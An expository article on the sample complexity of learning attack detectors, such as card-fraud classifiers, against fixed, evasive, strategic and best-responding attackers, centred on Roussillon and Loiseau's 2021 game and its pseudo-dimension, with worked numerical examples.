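# How many examples it takes to learn to detect attackers who adapt to the detector

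## Detection as a learning problem, and four kinds of attacker

Attack detection means picking out hostile activity, such as fraudulent payments, spam or network intrusions, from a much larger amount of ordinary activity. Banks cannot check millions of card payments by hand, so they train a detector on past payments they already know to be fraudulent or legitimate. Computer scientists treat this as binary classification, like deciding whether a medical scan shows an abnormality. Unlike a tumour, however, a fraudster reacts to the detector and will try something else when payments stop going through.

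Learning theory is the branch of computer science that studies how many examples a learner needs to predict reliably. For problems like the scan, theorists have had good answers since the 1980s and nearly complete ones since 2015. For fraud, the number depends on what attackers can change about their behaviour and how they choose those changes.

### A fraud detector and its mistakes

Suppose a bank wants to stop fraudulent card payments. It receives each payment as a feature vector, a list of numbers such as the amount, the hour and the distance from the cardholder's home. Let $x$ be one such vector and $V$ the set of all possible ones. The usual model treats legitimate payments as random draws from some distribution $P_0$ over $V$. A share $p_a$ of all payments are attacks. The label $y$ is 1 for an attack and 0 for a legitimate payment. A detector $h$ either flags a vector, $h(x)=1$, or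 lets it pass, $h(x)=0$.

A detector can go wrong in two ways. It can flag a legitimate payment (a false alarm) or pass a fraudulent one (a missed attack). The error of a detector is the probability that a random payment produces either mistake:

$$L(h)=\Pr[h(x)\neq y]=(1-p_a)\Pr[h(x)=1\mid y=0]+p_a\Pr[h(x)=0\mid y=1].$$

Plain error can be a misleading measure when attacks are rare. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, use a public dataset of 284,807 payments that European cardholders made in September 2013. Only 0.172% of them, or about 490, were fraudulent. A detector that passes every payment therefore has an error of only 0.172% but stops no fraud. One remedy is to require an error rate far below the fraud rate. The other is to assign one cost to each false alarm and another to each missed attack. Roussillon and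 Loiseau do this, and both costs may depend on the payment. Most of the theory nevertheless uses plain error.

### What ε and δ stand for

The bank does not know the distribution its payments come from. It has $m$ labelled past payments, and the standard assumption is that these are independent draws from the same distribution as future payments. A learner is any procedure that turns such a sample into a detector.

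Even a sensible learner faces two separate risks. A finite sample gives a slightly blurred picture, so the detector will probably be a little worse than the best one available; ε is the amount of excess error the bank will tolerate. And the sample might be freakish, say a month in which every fraud happened to be a purchase of train tickets; δ is the probability of failure that the bank will accept on that account. Leslie Valiant's 1984 framework, called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, puts the two together. The bank fixes a class $H$ of candidate detectors in advance, and the learner must output a detector $\hat h$ with

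$$\Pr\Big[L(\hat h)\le \min_{h\in H}L(h)+\varepsilon\Big]\ge 1-\delta .$$

The sample complexity is the smallest $m$ for which some learner achieves this *whatever the distribution is*. Because it covers even the worst possible distribution, a particular bank with well-behaved data may need far fewer examples.

Theorists call a problem realizable if some rule in $H$ makes no errors, and agnostic if they don't assume such a rule exists. Fraud detection is surely agnostic, because a thief who buys the same groceries at the same shop as the cardholder produces the same vector, and no rule can classify both payments correctly. The realizable case is still worth studying because the arguments are simpler and theorists usually solve it first.

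### Why the size of the class matters, and VC dimension

Suppose for a moment that $H$ contains only $N$ rules and that one of them is perfect. Consider a bad rule, with error above ε. The chance that it gets all $m$ training examples right by luck is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m\le e^{-\varepsilon m}$. The chance that *any* bad rule gets through is then at most $N e^{-\varepsilon m}$, and this is no more than δ once

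$$m\ge\frac{\ln N+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

So a learner that picks any rule consistent with the sample succeeds with that many examples, and that number grows with the logarithm of the class's size.

Most useful classes are infinite, though, so $\ln N$ doesn't help. We can instead count the different patterns of flags and passes that the rules can produce on a given set of points, since two rules that agree on all of those points are interchangeable there. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, summarises that count. It is the size $d$ of the largest set of points that the class can *shatter*, meaning label in every possible way.

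The simplest interesting class consists of the rules "flag every payment of at least $t$ euros", one for each $t$. These rules shatter a single payment of 100 euros, because $t=50$ flags it and $t=150$ passes it. If there is a second payment of 200 euros, $t=50$ flags both, $t=150$ flags only the larger, and $t=250$ flags neither. No value of $t$ flags only the smaller, so the rules produce just three of the four possible patterns. The same is true of any two amounts, so the VC dimension is 1.

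The other extreme is the class of all possible detectors on a finite set $V$, with one detector for each subset of vectors that might be flagged. This class can produce every pattern of flags on $V$, so $d=|V|$. With 30 yes/no features, there are $2^{30}$ vectors, a little over a billion. Seeing some vectors also doesn't help the learner judge the others, because for every way of flagging the unseen vectors, the class contains a detector that flags them that way and fits the sample as well as any rule could.

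On $m$ different amounts, the threshold rules produce only $m+1$ of the $2^m$ possible patterns. In general, a class of VC dimension $d$ produces at most $(em/d)^d$ patterns on $m\ge d$ points (Sauer's lemma). The logarithm of this limit, about $d\log(m/d)$, replaces $\ln N$ in the finite argument, which is why the bounds depend on $d$. The replacement takes some extra work because which patterns count depends on the sample.

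### The classical sample complexities

The results for ordinary learning, where nobody adapts to anything, are the baseline against which every claim about adaptive attackers has to stand. Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability*, summarise them as follows, up to constant factors:

$$m_{\text{realizable}}\approx\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon},\qquad m_{\text{agnostic}}\approx\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

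The square arises in the agnostic case because every rule makes mistakes, so the learner can't eliminate a rule after one mistake, as it can in the realizable case. It has to tell a rule with 10% error from one with, say, 10.1%. The random noise in an average of $m$ observations shrinks only as $1/\sqrt m$, so getting it below $\varepsilon$ takes around $1/\varepsilon^2$ observations.

Some numbers help. Take the threshold rules ($d=1$) with δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.0001, which is about a seventeenth of the fraud rate in the card dataset. With all constants set to 1, the realizable formula gives roughly 40,000 payments and the agnostic one 400 million. The dataset is comfortably larger than the first and smaller than the second by a factor of more than a thousand. Happily, 400 million is too gloomy for rare attacks. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal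 VC Rates*, give a sharper bound, valid for ordinary learning as a special case, in which the excess error is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{L^*\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{m}}+\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{m},$$

where $L^*$ is the error of the best rule in the class. A very high threshold passes practically everything, so $L^*$ is at most about 0.00172 here, and the requirement drops to something like 700,000 payments. (The true constants are larger than 1, so these figures are only good for comparison with each other.)

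The $1/\varepsilon^2$ can arise even without noisy labels, which come from thieves who shop exactly like their victims. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies the case in which every vector has one true label but the true labelling may lie outside the class. An earlier lower bound of order $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ still applies in this case when rules in the class can disagree with each other on unboundedly many vectors, as two thresholds on a continuous scale can.

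The obvious way to try to achieve these rates is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which outputs the rule in $H$ that makes the fewest errors on the sample. ERM is optimal up to a constant in the agnostic case. In the realizable case it can need an extra factor of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ on the $d$ term, and Filmus and colleagues note that this is unavoidable for some classes.

ERM is a *proper* learner, which must output a rule from the class. An *improper* learner may output something else, typically a majority vote among several rules. Suppose the class contains the rules "flag amounts between $a$ and $b$", and a learner takes a vote among the ranges 10–20, 10–60 and 50–60 euros. The majority flags 10–20 and 50–60 but not the amounts in between, which no single range can do. According to *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (2024), it was an open problem for decades whether this freedom could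 remove the extra logarithm. Steve Hanneke solved it in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015) by constructing an improper learner without the logarithm. So in ordinary learning, improper learning can save at most a logarithm.

### Pseudo-dimension, for detectors that flag at random

A bank may prefer an unpredictable detector when attackers study how it works. A randomised detector has a detection probability function $\pi$ and flags vector $x$ with probability $\pi(x)$. VC dimension is defined only for classes of yes/no rules, so a class of these functions needs a different measure of complexity.

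Pseudo-dimension is the standard one. It is the largest number of points that can each be given a cut-off value so that the functions in the class produce every possible pattern of values above and below the cut-offs. *Geometrically Constrained Learning II* (2026) describes it equivalently as the VC dimension of the yes/no rules "is $f(x)$ greater than τ?", which take the pair $(x,\tau)$ as input.

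Suppose the bank flags a payment of $A$ euros with probability $\min(1,A/s)$, where $s>0$ is the only number it can tune. For a payment of 50 euros with cut-off 0.5, the bank can put the probability above or below the cut-off, since the probability is at least 0.5 exactly when $s\le 100$. Add a payment of 200 euros with cut-off 0.8, which the probability reaches exactly when $s\le 250$. Any $s$ that puts the first payment above its cut-off also puts the second above, so the pattern "first above, second below" never occurs. For any two payments and cut-offs, one limit on $s$ is at least as large as the other, so at least one mixed pattern is always missing and the pseudo-dimension is 1. If the bank could instead choose every probability separately, it could produce every pattern with all cut-offs set to 0.5, and the pseudo-dimension would be $|V|$.

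The matching sample bound appears in Dütting, Feldman and colleagues (2025), *The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts*. If no function in the class exceeds $H_{\max}$ in absolute value, then

$$m=O\!\left(\Big(\frac{H_{\max}}{\varepsilon}\Big)^2\big(\text{Pdim}+\ln(1/\delta)\big)\right)$$

samples are enough to bring every function's sample average within ε of its true mean, all at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Whichever function looks best on the sample is then within 2ε of the best, because the sample can flatter it by at most ε and slight the true winner by at most ε.

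The factor $H_{\max}$ is easy to overlook, but it matters. Dütting and colleagues study an employer who sets a pay scheme and workers who respond with the effort that suits them best. Schemes with and without a cap on payments have essentially the same pseudo-dimension, yet without the cap no finite number of samples is enough. A bank that measures its losses in euros rather than in errors faces the same risk.

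### Four attackers and the loss each one causes

The four models below differ in what the attacker can change. In their basic form, the models with a starting vector assume that the training sample contains vectors from before anyone adapted, and that attackers adapt only once the detector is in use. They also assume that changing a vector doesn't change its label, so a fraud that looks like a grocery bill is still a fraud.

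**The fixed attacker** changes nothing. Attacks follow one distribution $P_1$ over $V$, whatever the detector is, and the defender's loss is the ordinary error $L(h)$. On a finite $V$ it splits into a separate term for each vector:

$$L(h)=\sum_{x\in V}\Big[(1-p_a)P_0(x)\,h(x)+p_a P_1(x)\,(1-h(x))\Big].$$

The best possible detector therefore decides separately for each vector, flagging $x$ when $p_aP_1(x)>(1-p_a)P_0(x)$. If the two distributions are unrestricted, the set of flagged vectors could be any subset of $V$.

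**The worst-case evader** starts from a given vector $x$ and may move to any vector in a reachable set $N(x)$. For images, a common choice is every picture that differs from the original by at most a small amount in each pixel. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, brought this attacker into PAC learning. The loss is the probability that something within reach gets the wrong answer:

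$$L_N(h)=\Pr\big[\text{there is a } z\in N(x)\text{ with } h(z)\neq y\big].$$

If $N(x)$ contains only $x$, this is ordinary error. Robust ERM minimises the same quantity on the sample. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, treats adversarial training, which trains a model on deliberately altered examples, as a rough implementation of robust ERM.

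This loss applies to both labels, so a legitimate payment counts as an error if any vector within its reach would set off the detector, even though no customer is trying to get flagged. For fraud, it would be better to let only the attacks move, which gives $\Pr[y=1,\ \text{some } z\in N(x)\text{ passes}]+\Pr[y=0,\ h(x)=1]$. Cullina and colleagues show that enlarging the reachable sets can raise but never lower the loss of the best available rule. Sample complexity is the number of examples needed to get close to that loss, however high it is. Even if a theorem shows that evasion requires no extra examples, much more fraud may still get through.

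**The strategic agent** also starts from a given vector but has to pay to leave it. In the model of Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2021), *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, each agent has a number $r$, which in the bank's terms is how much the agent values a pass, and moving from $x$ to $z$ costs $c(z;x)$. The agent picks

$$\Delta(x,r;h)\in\arg\max_{z\in V}\Big[r\cdot\mathbf 1\{h(z)=0\}-c(z;x)\Big],$$

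and the defender's loss is $\Pr[h(\Delta(x,r;h))\neq y]$. An agent who already passes stays put. An agent who faces a flag moves only if some vector that passes costs less to reach than the pass is worth (ties aside). Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification*, describe the same behaviour with a graph, in which an arrow from $x$ to $z$ means that the move is feasible.

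This model includes several others as special cases. Sundaram and colleagues observe that setting $r=0$ for everybody gives ordinary learning, and that giving everybody the same positive $r$ gives the usual form of strategic classification, in which honest and dishonest applicants all want the same outcome. If every agent instead wants the *opposite* of the correct label, equally strongly, the result is the worst-case evader, whose reachable set consists of the moves worth making to get that label.

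The difference is visible in individual payments. Suppose the detector flags every payment of 380 euros or more, amounts are in whole euros, and anyone who changes an amount can change it by at most 50 euros.

| Payment | Nobody moves | Worst-case evader (both labels) | Strategic agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate, 360 euros | Correct | Error: 410 is within reach | Correct: already passes |
| Legitimate, 400 euros | False alarm | False alarm | Correct: customer drops to 379 |
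| Fraudulent, 400 euros | Correct | Missed attack | Missed attack |
| Fraudulent, 450 euros | Correct | Correct: nothing within reach passes | Correct: passing costs too much |

The two kinds of movement cause the same missed attack but have opposite effects on the honest customers. The strategic customer at 400 euros corrects one of the bank's mistakes.

**The best-responding attacker**, in the sense used from here on, has no starting vector at all. A thief with a stolen card number has no "true" payment to disguise and can pick any behaviour in $V$ from scratch. Roussillon and Loiseau let this attacker receive $U^u(x)$ if the attack goes undetected and lose $U^d(x)$ if the detector flags it. Legitimate payments still come from $P_0$ and do not react, and each false alarm costs the bank $C_{\text{fa}}(x)$. Against a randomised detector π, the defender's loss is

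$$L(\pi)=p_a\max_{x\in V}\Big[U^u(x)(1-\pi(x))-U^d(x)\pi(x)\Big]+(1-p_a)\sum_{x\in V}C_{\text{fa}}(x)P_0(x)\pi(x).$$

The first term is the attacker's payoff, which the bank pays, and the second is the cost of false alarms. If the bank doesn't know which of several types of attacker it faces, the first term becomes the average of each type's maximum payoff, weighted by how likely that type is. In the card example, an undetected thief gains the amount of the payment and a detected one gains nothing. Under the 380-euro rule above, such a thief would charge 379 euros every time. Unlike the other three losses, this one is an amount of money rather than a probability of error, and it doesn't include a distribution of attacks.

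How adaptation changes the number of examples needed depends on who adapts and how. When attackers choose from scratch to maximise a payoff, Roussillon and Loiseau find the learning problem simpler than with fixed attackers, which suggests that fewer examples are needed. Against worst-case evaders, the number stays the same up to a constant factor, as Montasser proved for the realizable case in August 2026 and Hanneke and Shaeiri proved for both cases in September. When legitimate users also game the rule, learning can take more examples. Cohen and colleagues find that the number can increase by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of reachable vectors, and Filmus and colleagues construct an example in which the increase has no limit.

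## The case that best-responding attackers simplify detection

The claim that adaptive attackers make a detector easier to learn comes from a game that Roussillon and Loiseau published in 2021. It extends a simpler 2017 game, which already shows why it helps a defender to know what attackers want.

### The 2017 game

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2017) models a single attacker who picks a feature vector $x$ and collects a reward $R(x)$ whether or not the detector flags it. If it is flagged, the attacker loses a fixed amount $c_d$, which is the same for every vector. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, plus a penalty for false alarms. This model fits malicious apps reasonably well, because they have usually earned some advertising money by the time the app store removes them. Dritsoula and colleagues note that it fits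 spam poorly, because a blocked email earns the spammer nothing.

They look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone. Suppose the attacker sometimes uses a vector with reward 50 and sometimes one with reward 60. An attacker would only do this if both were equally good after allowing for the risk, so the defender's probability of flagging the second vector must be exactly $10/c_d$ higher. The probability of a flag therefore rises linearly with the reward across all the vectors the attacker uses.

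The defender can produce that pattern by choosing at random among simple detectors, each of which flags every vector whose reward reaches some threshold. If all the rewards differ, there are $|V|+1$ such detectors out of $2^{|V|}$ possible ones, and Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the defender loses nothing by ignoring the rest. In one of their examples, the attacker chooses how often to access a valuable server, from 0 to 100 times, gaining 1 unit per access and losing 120 if the detector flags the attack. The defender then chooses from a run of consecutive thresholds, picking each one except those at the ends with probability 1/120.

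In equilibrium, the attacker uses each vector that the defender flags sometimes but not always in proportion to how often normal users produce it. So the attacker copies normal behaviour, but only the part that brings a high reward.

None of this fits bank fraud very well. A thief gets nothing if the bank blocks the payment, so the difference in payoff between success and failure depends on the payment. There are also many types of thief, and the 2017 game includes only one.

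### The 2021 game

Suppose there are $k$ types of attacker, and that a random attacker is of type $i$ with probability $p_i$. Each type has its own payoffs, $U_i^u(x)$ for an attack that passes and $-U_i^d(x)$ for one that the detector flags. The bank loses whatever the attacker gains, on top of the false-alarm costs $C_{\text{fa}}(x)\ge 0$. The payoffs can be any functions at all, so long as every attacker would rather pass than get a flag, which means that $U_i^u(x)+U_i^d(x)>0$. (The 2017 game is the special case with one type, $U^u=R$ and $U^d=c_d-R$.)

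In the basic version, both sides know the payoffs, the false-alarm costs, the distribution $P_0$ of legitimate payments, the share $p_a$ of attacks and the probabilities $p_i$, but the bank doesn't know which type of attacker it is facing. Economists call this a Bayesian game. In equilibrium, each type does as well as it can against the detector, and the detector does as well as it can on average against the types.

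The bank has to randomise. If it always used the rule "flag 380 euros or more", the thief would always charge 379. The bank would then want to flag 379, the thief would move again, and they would never settle. The bank's strategy is therefore a probability distribution over detectors. There are $2^{|V|}$ detectors, and with 30 yes/no features $|V|$ is over a billion, so nobody could write such a distribution down.

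Most of that detail is irrelevant. An attacker who uses $x$ cares about the chance that $x$ is flagged, not which of the bank's detectors flags it. The same goes for false alarms. Both sides' payoffs therefore depend only on the detection probability function $\pi$, which has one number per vector. The bank can achieve any $\pi$ by drawing $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and flagging $x$ whenever $\pi(x)\ge t$, which happens with probability $\pi(x)$. This reduces the problem from $2^{|V|}$ probabilities to $|V|$, which is still a billion in the example.

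One more simplification settles what the bank should aim for. The game isn't quite zero-sum, because the bank's false-alarm bill goes to nobody. But the attacker has no influence over that bill. If someone paid the attacker a bonus equal to it (scaled to match), the best choice of $x$ would stay the same, and now one side's gain would be exactly the other's loss. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy is one that makes the worst case as good as possible. So the bank should choose $\pi$ to minimise the loss $L(\pi)$ already given for this kind of attacker. The false-alarm term stays the same, and the first term, averaged over the types, becomes

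$$p_a\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i\max_{x\in V}\Big[U_i^u(x)(1-\pi(x))-U_i^d(x)\pi(x)\Big].$$

It also follows that the bank's best strategy is the same whether attackers study the detector first or have to guess at it.

### The least flagging that will do

Minimising $L$ directly still means choosing $|V|$ numbers. Roussillon and Loiseau instead ask how much the bank should let each type of attacker make. This allowance is $G_i$ for type $i$, and $G=(G_1,\dots,G_k)$.

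To hold type $i$ to $G_i$, the bank has to make sure that no vector is worth more than that:

$$U_i^u(x)(1-\pi(x))-U_i^d(x)\pi(x)\le G_i \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \pi(x)\ge\frac{U_i^u(x)-G_i}{U_i^u(x)+U_i^d(x)}.$$

This has to hold for every type at once, so $\pi(x)$ must be at least the largest of the $k$ fractions, and a probability can't be negative. The smallest function that meets all these requirements is

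$$\pi_G(x)=\max\left\{0,\ \max_i\frac{U_i^u(x)-G_i}{U_i^u(x)+U_i^d(x)}\right\}.$$

The bank has no reason to flag more than this, since every extra flag risks a false alarm. It can't push a type's payoff below what the type would get if the bank flagged everything, so $G_i$ ranges from $\max_x(-U_i^d(x))$ to $\max_x U_i^u(x)$. Within that range, $\pi_G$ never exceeds 1.

A small example has three vectors and two attacker types. A flagged attacker gets nothing ($U^d=0$), and the bank wants to limit each type's payoff to 4.

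| Vector | Type 1 gains | Type 2 gains | Flagging needed against type 1 | Flagging needed against type 2 | $\pi_G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 10 | 2 | 0.6 | None | 0.6 |
| $x_2$ | 6 | 8 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_3$ | 2 | 4 | None | None | 0 |

Type 1 now expects 4 from $x_1$, 3 from $x_2$ and 2 from $x_3$. Type 2 expects 0.8, 4 and 4. The most each type can expect is its allowance.

### Why the bank can ignore every other detector

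The loss that the bank would suffer if every type took its full allowance is

$$B(G)=p_a\sum_i p_iG_i+(1-p_a)\sum_{x\in V}C_{\text{fa}}(x)P_0(x)\pi_G(x).$$

(Roussillon and Loiseau write this with the opposite sign, as a payoff $U^D(G)$ to maximise. Their appendix prints the false-alarm term with the wrong sign in a couple of places, but the definition in the main text is right.)

Their Proposition 1 is that if $G^*$ minimises $B$, then $\pi_{G^*}$ minimises $L$ over *all* detection probability functions, and the two minimum values are equal. This isn't obvious, because some types may be unable to reach their allowances. With $G=(8,1)$ in the example, holding type 2 to 1 means flagging $x_1$ half the time, which leaves type 1 with at most 5. That is below its allowance of 8, so $B(8,1)$ overstates the bank's loss. The set of allowances that every type can reach exactly may be non-convex,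 which would make it hard to search only within that set. The proof avoids this problem by using two inequalities.

**Step 1: $L(\pi_G)\le B(G)$ for every $G$.** By construction, type $i$ can make at most $G_i$ against $\pi_G$, so the first term of $L(\pi_G)$ is at most $p_a\sum_i p_iG_i$. The false-alarm terms of $L(\pi_G)$ and $B(G)$ are the same. In particular, $L(\pi_{G^*})\le B(G^*)$.

**Step 2: $L(\pi)\ge B(G^*)$ for every $\pi$.** Take any $\pi$ and let $G_i^\pi$ be the most that type $i$ can make against it. These amounts always lie in the permitted range. Since $\pi$ holds each type to $G_i^\pi$, and $\pi_{G^\pi}$ is the least flagging that does so, $\pi(x)\ge\pi_{G^\pi}(x)$ at every $x$. False alarms under $\pi$ therefore cost at least as much as under $\pi_{G^\pi}$, which gives

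$$L(\pi)=p_a\sum_i p_iG_i^\pi+(1-p_a)\sum_x C_{\text{fa}}(x)P_0(x)\pi(x)\ \ge\ B(G^\pi)\ \ge\ B(G^*).$$

Combining these bounds gives $L(\pi_{G^*})\le B(G^*)\le L(\pi)$ for every $\pi$, which proves the proposition. Setting $\pi=\pi_{G^*}$ shows that $L(\pi_{G^*})=B(G^*)$, so at the optimum every type with positive probability makes exactly its allowance. None of the senseless allowances can be the best one, so they do no harm.

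The bank now chooses $k$ numbers instead of $|V|$. The argument also holds for continuous features if the payoffs are continuous and a flag always changes the attacker's payoff by at least some fixed amount.

### Solving two examples

To finish the three-vector example, suppose that 20% of payments are attacks, split equally between the types, that each false alarm adds 2 to the loss, and that legitimate payments have the vectors $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ with probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. (These numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic and don't resemble a real bank's.) Then $B(4,4)=1.216$, while the minimum loss is 1.132, at $G^*=(3,4)$, where $\pi=(0.7,0.5,0)$. The best of the eight detectors that don't randomise flags $x_1$ and $x_2$ and has a loss of 1.4.

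The attackers' behaviour in equilibrium follows from the bank's side of the bargain. If the bank flags $x$ with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, it can't prefer flagging $x$ more or less often, so the gain from catching attacks there must exactly offset the cost of false alarms. Writing $\alpha_i(x)$ for the probability that type $i$ uses $x$, this means

$$\sum_i p_i\,\alpha_i(x)\big(U_i^u(x)+U_i^d(x)\big)=\frac{1-p_a}{p_a}\,C_{\text{fa}}(x)P_0(x).$$

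In the example, type 1 uses $x_1$ 16% of the time and $x_2$ the other 84%, even though $x_1$ is more lucrative. Type 2 uses $x_2$ 17% of the time and $x_3$ the rest.

Roussillon and Loiseau also set up a game with the card-payment data and a single type of thief, who as before keeps the amount $A$ of any payment that passes. Blocking a legitimate payment costs the bank a fraction $\ell$ of its amount. The formula becomes $\pi_G(A)=\max(0,1-G/A)$, so the bank passes every payment up to $G$ euros and flags larger ones with a probability that rises with the amount. The thief who used to charge 379 euros every time can now expect $G$ euros from any payment above $G$ and less from a smaller one.

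It is easy to work out the best $G$ here. Raising it by one euro costs the bank $p_a$, since every thief makes a euro more, and saves $(1-p_a)\,\ell\,\Pr[A>G]$ in false alarms. These balance when

$$\Pr[A>G]=\frac{p_a}{(1-p_a)\,\ell},$$

where the probability is over legitimate payments. With $\ell=0.006$, the bank should set $G$ at the amount that about 29% of legitimate payments exceed. With $\ell=0.074$, it is the amount that 2.3% exceed. Roussillon and Loiseau's trained detectors flag a payment of 700 euros with probability of roughly 0.9 in the one case and 0.1 in the other, which corresponds to a $G$ of about 70 and 630 euros. So the bank needs just one fact about how its customers spend, a single quantile. Above $G$, the thief's payments have the same distribution of amounts as everyone else's, the same camouflage as in the 2017 game.

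With several types, the allowances also depend on how common each type is. An extra unit of allowance for type $i$ costs the bank $p_ap_i$, which is small when the type is rare. Roussillon and Loiseau simulate a game with 101 vectors, numbered 0 to 100, in which one type prefers high numbers and the other low ones. When they change the mix from equal shares to 95% and 5%, the rare type can use more rewarding vectors than before, and the common type is limited to less rewarding ones.

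### Threshold detectors on π

Once the bank has found $G^*$, it can turn the probabilities into flags with the random threshold described earlier, flagging $x$ when $\pi_{G^*}(x)\ge t$. This gives Roussillon and Loiseau's Theorem 1, that for some $G$ the bank can reach its equilibrium payoff using only detectors of this form. In the three-vector example, a threshold up to 0.5 flags both $x_1$ and $x_2$, one between 0.5 and 0.7 flags only $x_1$, and a higher one flags nothing. The bank therefore uses three of the eight detectors, with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3.

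The condition $\pi_G(x)\ge t$ has a concrete meaning when $t$ is positive. It holds when at least one type would still make its allowance or more from $x$ if the bank flagged $x$ with probability $t$:

$$\max_i\Big\{U_i^u(x)-G_i-t\big(U_i^u(x)+U_i^d(x)\big)\Big\}\ge 0.$$

If the payoffs are linear in the features, each attacker type contributes one linear rule, and the detector flags whatever any of those rules flags. In general, the attackers' payoffs determine the shape of the boundary between flags and passes. A bank that trains a linear detector for convenience may not reach the optimum however much data it has.

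### How complex is the class of candidate detectors?

Roussillon and Loiseau conclude that strategic attackers make learning simpler, because the functions $\pi_G$ form a class of low pseudo-dimension. They explain that "worst-case attacks are predictable while classical learning is chaotic". An attacker who maximises a payoff that the bank knows will only go where that payoff is highest, whereas a fixed attacker might do anything.

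They illustrate the low pseudo-dimension with a pair of vectors that the class can't shatter, but they don't give a number for the pseudo-dimension. The following argument, which isn't in their paper, shows that it is at most $k$ when there are $k$ types.

Take a vector $x$ and a cut-off $t>0$. (A cut-off of 0 or less is useless for shattering, since $\pi_G(x)$ is never below it.) From the formula for $\pi_G$,

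$$\pi_G(x)<t\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad G_i>b_i\ \text{ for every } i,\qquad\text{where } b_i=U_i^u(x)-t\big(U_i^u(x)+U_i^d(x)\big).$$

So the allowances that put $x$ below its cut-off form an orthant, the $k$-dimensional version of a quarter-plane, with its corner at $(b_1,\dots,b_k)$. Each pair of a vector and a cut-off has its own corner.

Suppose the class could shatter $k+1$ such pairs. For each type $i$, we select the pair whose corner has the largest $b_i$, which selects at most $k$ pairs and leaves out at least one. Shattering requires that all the selected pairs can be below their cut-offs while some other pair is not. But if the selected pairs are all below, then every $G_i$ exceeds the largest $b_i$ of any pair, so every other pair is below its cut-off too. This pattern is therefore impossible, and the pseudo-dimension is at most $k$. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) picks extreme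 points in the same way to show that boxes in $d$ dimensions have VC dimension at most $2d$. It needs two points per coordinate because a box has two sides in each direction, while an orthant has only one.

The three-vector example reaches the bound. With a cut-off of 0.5 for each vector, $x_1$ is below when $G_1>5$ and $G_2>1$, and $x_2$ is below when $G_1>3$ and $G_2>4$. The allowances $(6,5)$, $(4,5)$, $(6,3)$ and $(2,2)$ produce all four patterns, so the pseudo-dimension is exactly 2. Adding $x_3$ with the same cut-off doesn't produce all eight patterns, because $x_3$ is below whenever $G_1>1$ and $G_2>2$, which is true if the other two are below.

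Similar reasoning works in other games where one side commits to a strategy and the other best-responds. *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games* (2025) bounds a pseudo-dimension using the fact that the leader's payoff against a follower of known type is piecewise linear in the leader's strategy.

Roussillon and Loiseau also support their claim by noting that the threshold detectors in Theorem 1 have a VC dimension of only 1. This is true, but it applies to one fixed $G$. A fixed $G$ orders the vectors from most to least suspicious, and thresholds on that order have VC dimension 1 for the same reason as thresholds on the amount of a payment.

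However, the bank has to learn $G$, and the order can change with it. At $G=(3,4)$ the bank flags $x_1$ more often than $x_2$, and a threshold of 0.6 flags only $x_1$. At $G=(8,4)$ the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.5, and a threshold of 0.4 flags only $x_2$. Other thresholds flag both or neither, so when $G$ and $t$ can both vary, the class shatters the pair and its VC dimension is at least 2.

The VC dimension still can't be very large. With one type, the condition for a flag is linear in $G$ and $t$, so the pairs $(G,t)$ that flag a given vector form a half-plane. A lemma in *Differentially Private Quasi-Concave Optimization* (2025) covers this arrangement, in which the inputs are half-spaces and each rule is a point, and gives a VC dimension of at most 2. With $k$ types, a detector flags $x$ if any of $k$ such conditions holds, and counting patterns with Sauer's lemma bounds the VC dimension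 at order $k\log k$.

In the 2017 game, by contrast, the VC dimension is 1 even before the defender has learned anything. Since $\pi_G(x)=\max\{0,(R(x)-G)/c_d\}$, vectors with higher rewards are always at least as suspicious, and thresholds on the reward are enough for every $G$. For the 2021 game, the pseudo-dimension is the more useful measure, because the bank learns $G$ from data but draws $t$ at random, so it doesn't have to learn $t$.

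### The fixed attacker, for comparison

Against a fixed attacker, any subset of $V$ could be the right set to flag, so the class of candidate detectors has VC dimension $|V|$. With 30 yes/no features, that dimension is over a billion, but it falls to at most 2 if there are two types of attacker and both best-respond to the detector.

Roussillon and Loiseau present this as a drastic fall in complexity caused by strategic attackers. Cullina and colleagues had already shown that, when attackers modify an existing vector, adaptation can raise or lower the VC dimension. Roussillon and Loiseau's comparison is correct on its own terms, but it changes two things at once. The attackers now respond to the detector, and the bank knows their payoffs in advance. With $k$ types, those payoffs amount to $2k|V|$ numbers, and the baseline bank gets no comparable information.

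### Is the comparison fair?

Suppose first that the attackers still best-respond but the bank has no idea of their payoffs. One type is enough to show what happens. Let $U^d=0$, and pick any function $\pi$ with values from 0 up to but not including 1. If the attacker's payoff happens to be $U^u(x)=G/(1-\pi(x))$, then

$$\pi_G(x)=1-\frac{G}{U^u(x)}=\pi(x).$$

So every such function is $\pi_G$ for some payoff, and with a suitable false-alarm cost it is also optimal. The class of candidates again has pseudo-dimension $|V|$, so the entire advantage over the baseline is lost, and an attacker who maximises an unknown payoff is no more predictable than one who follows an unknown distribution.

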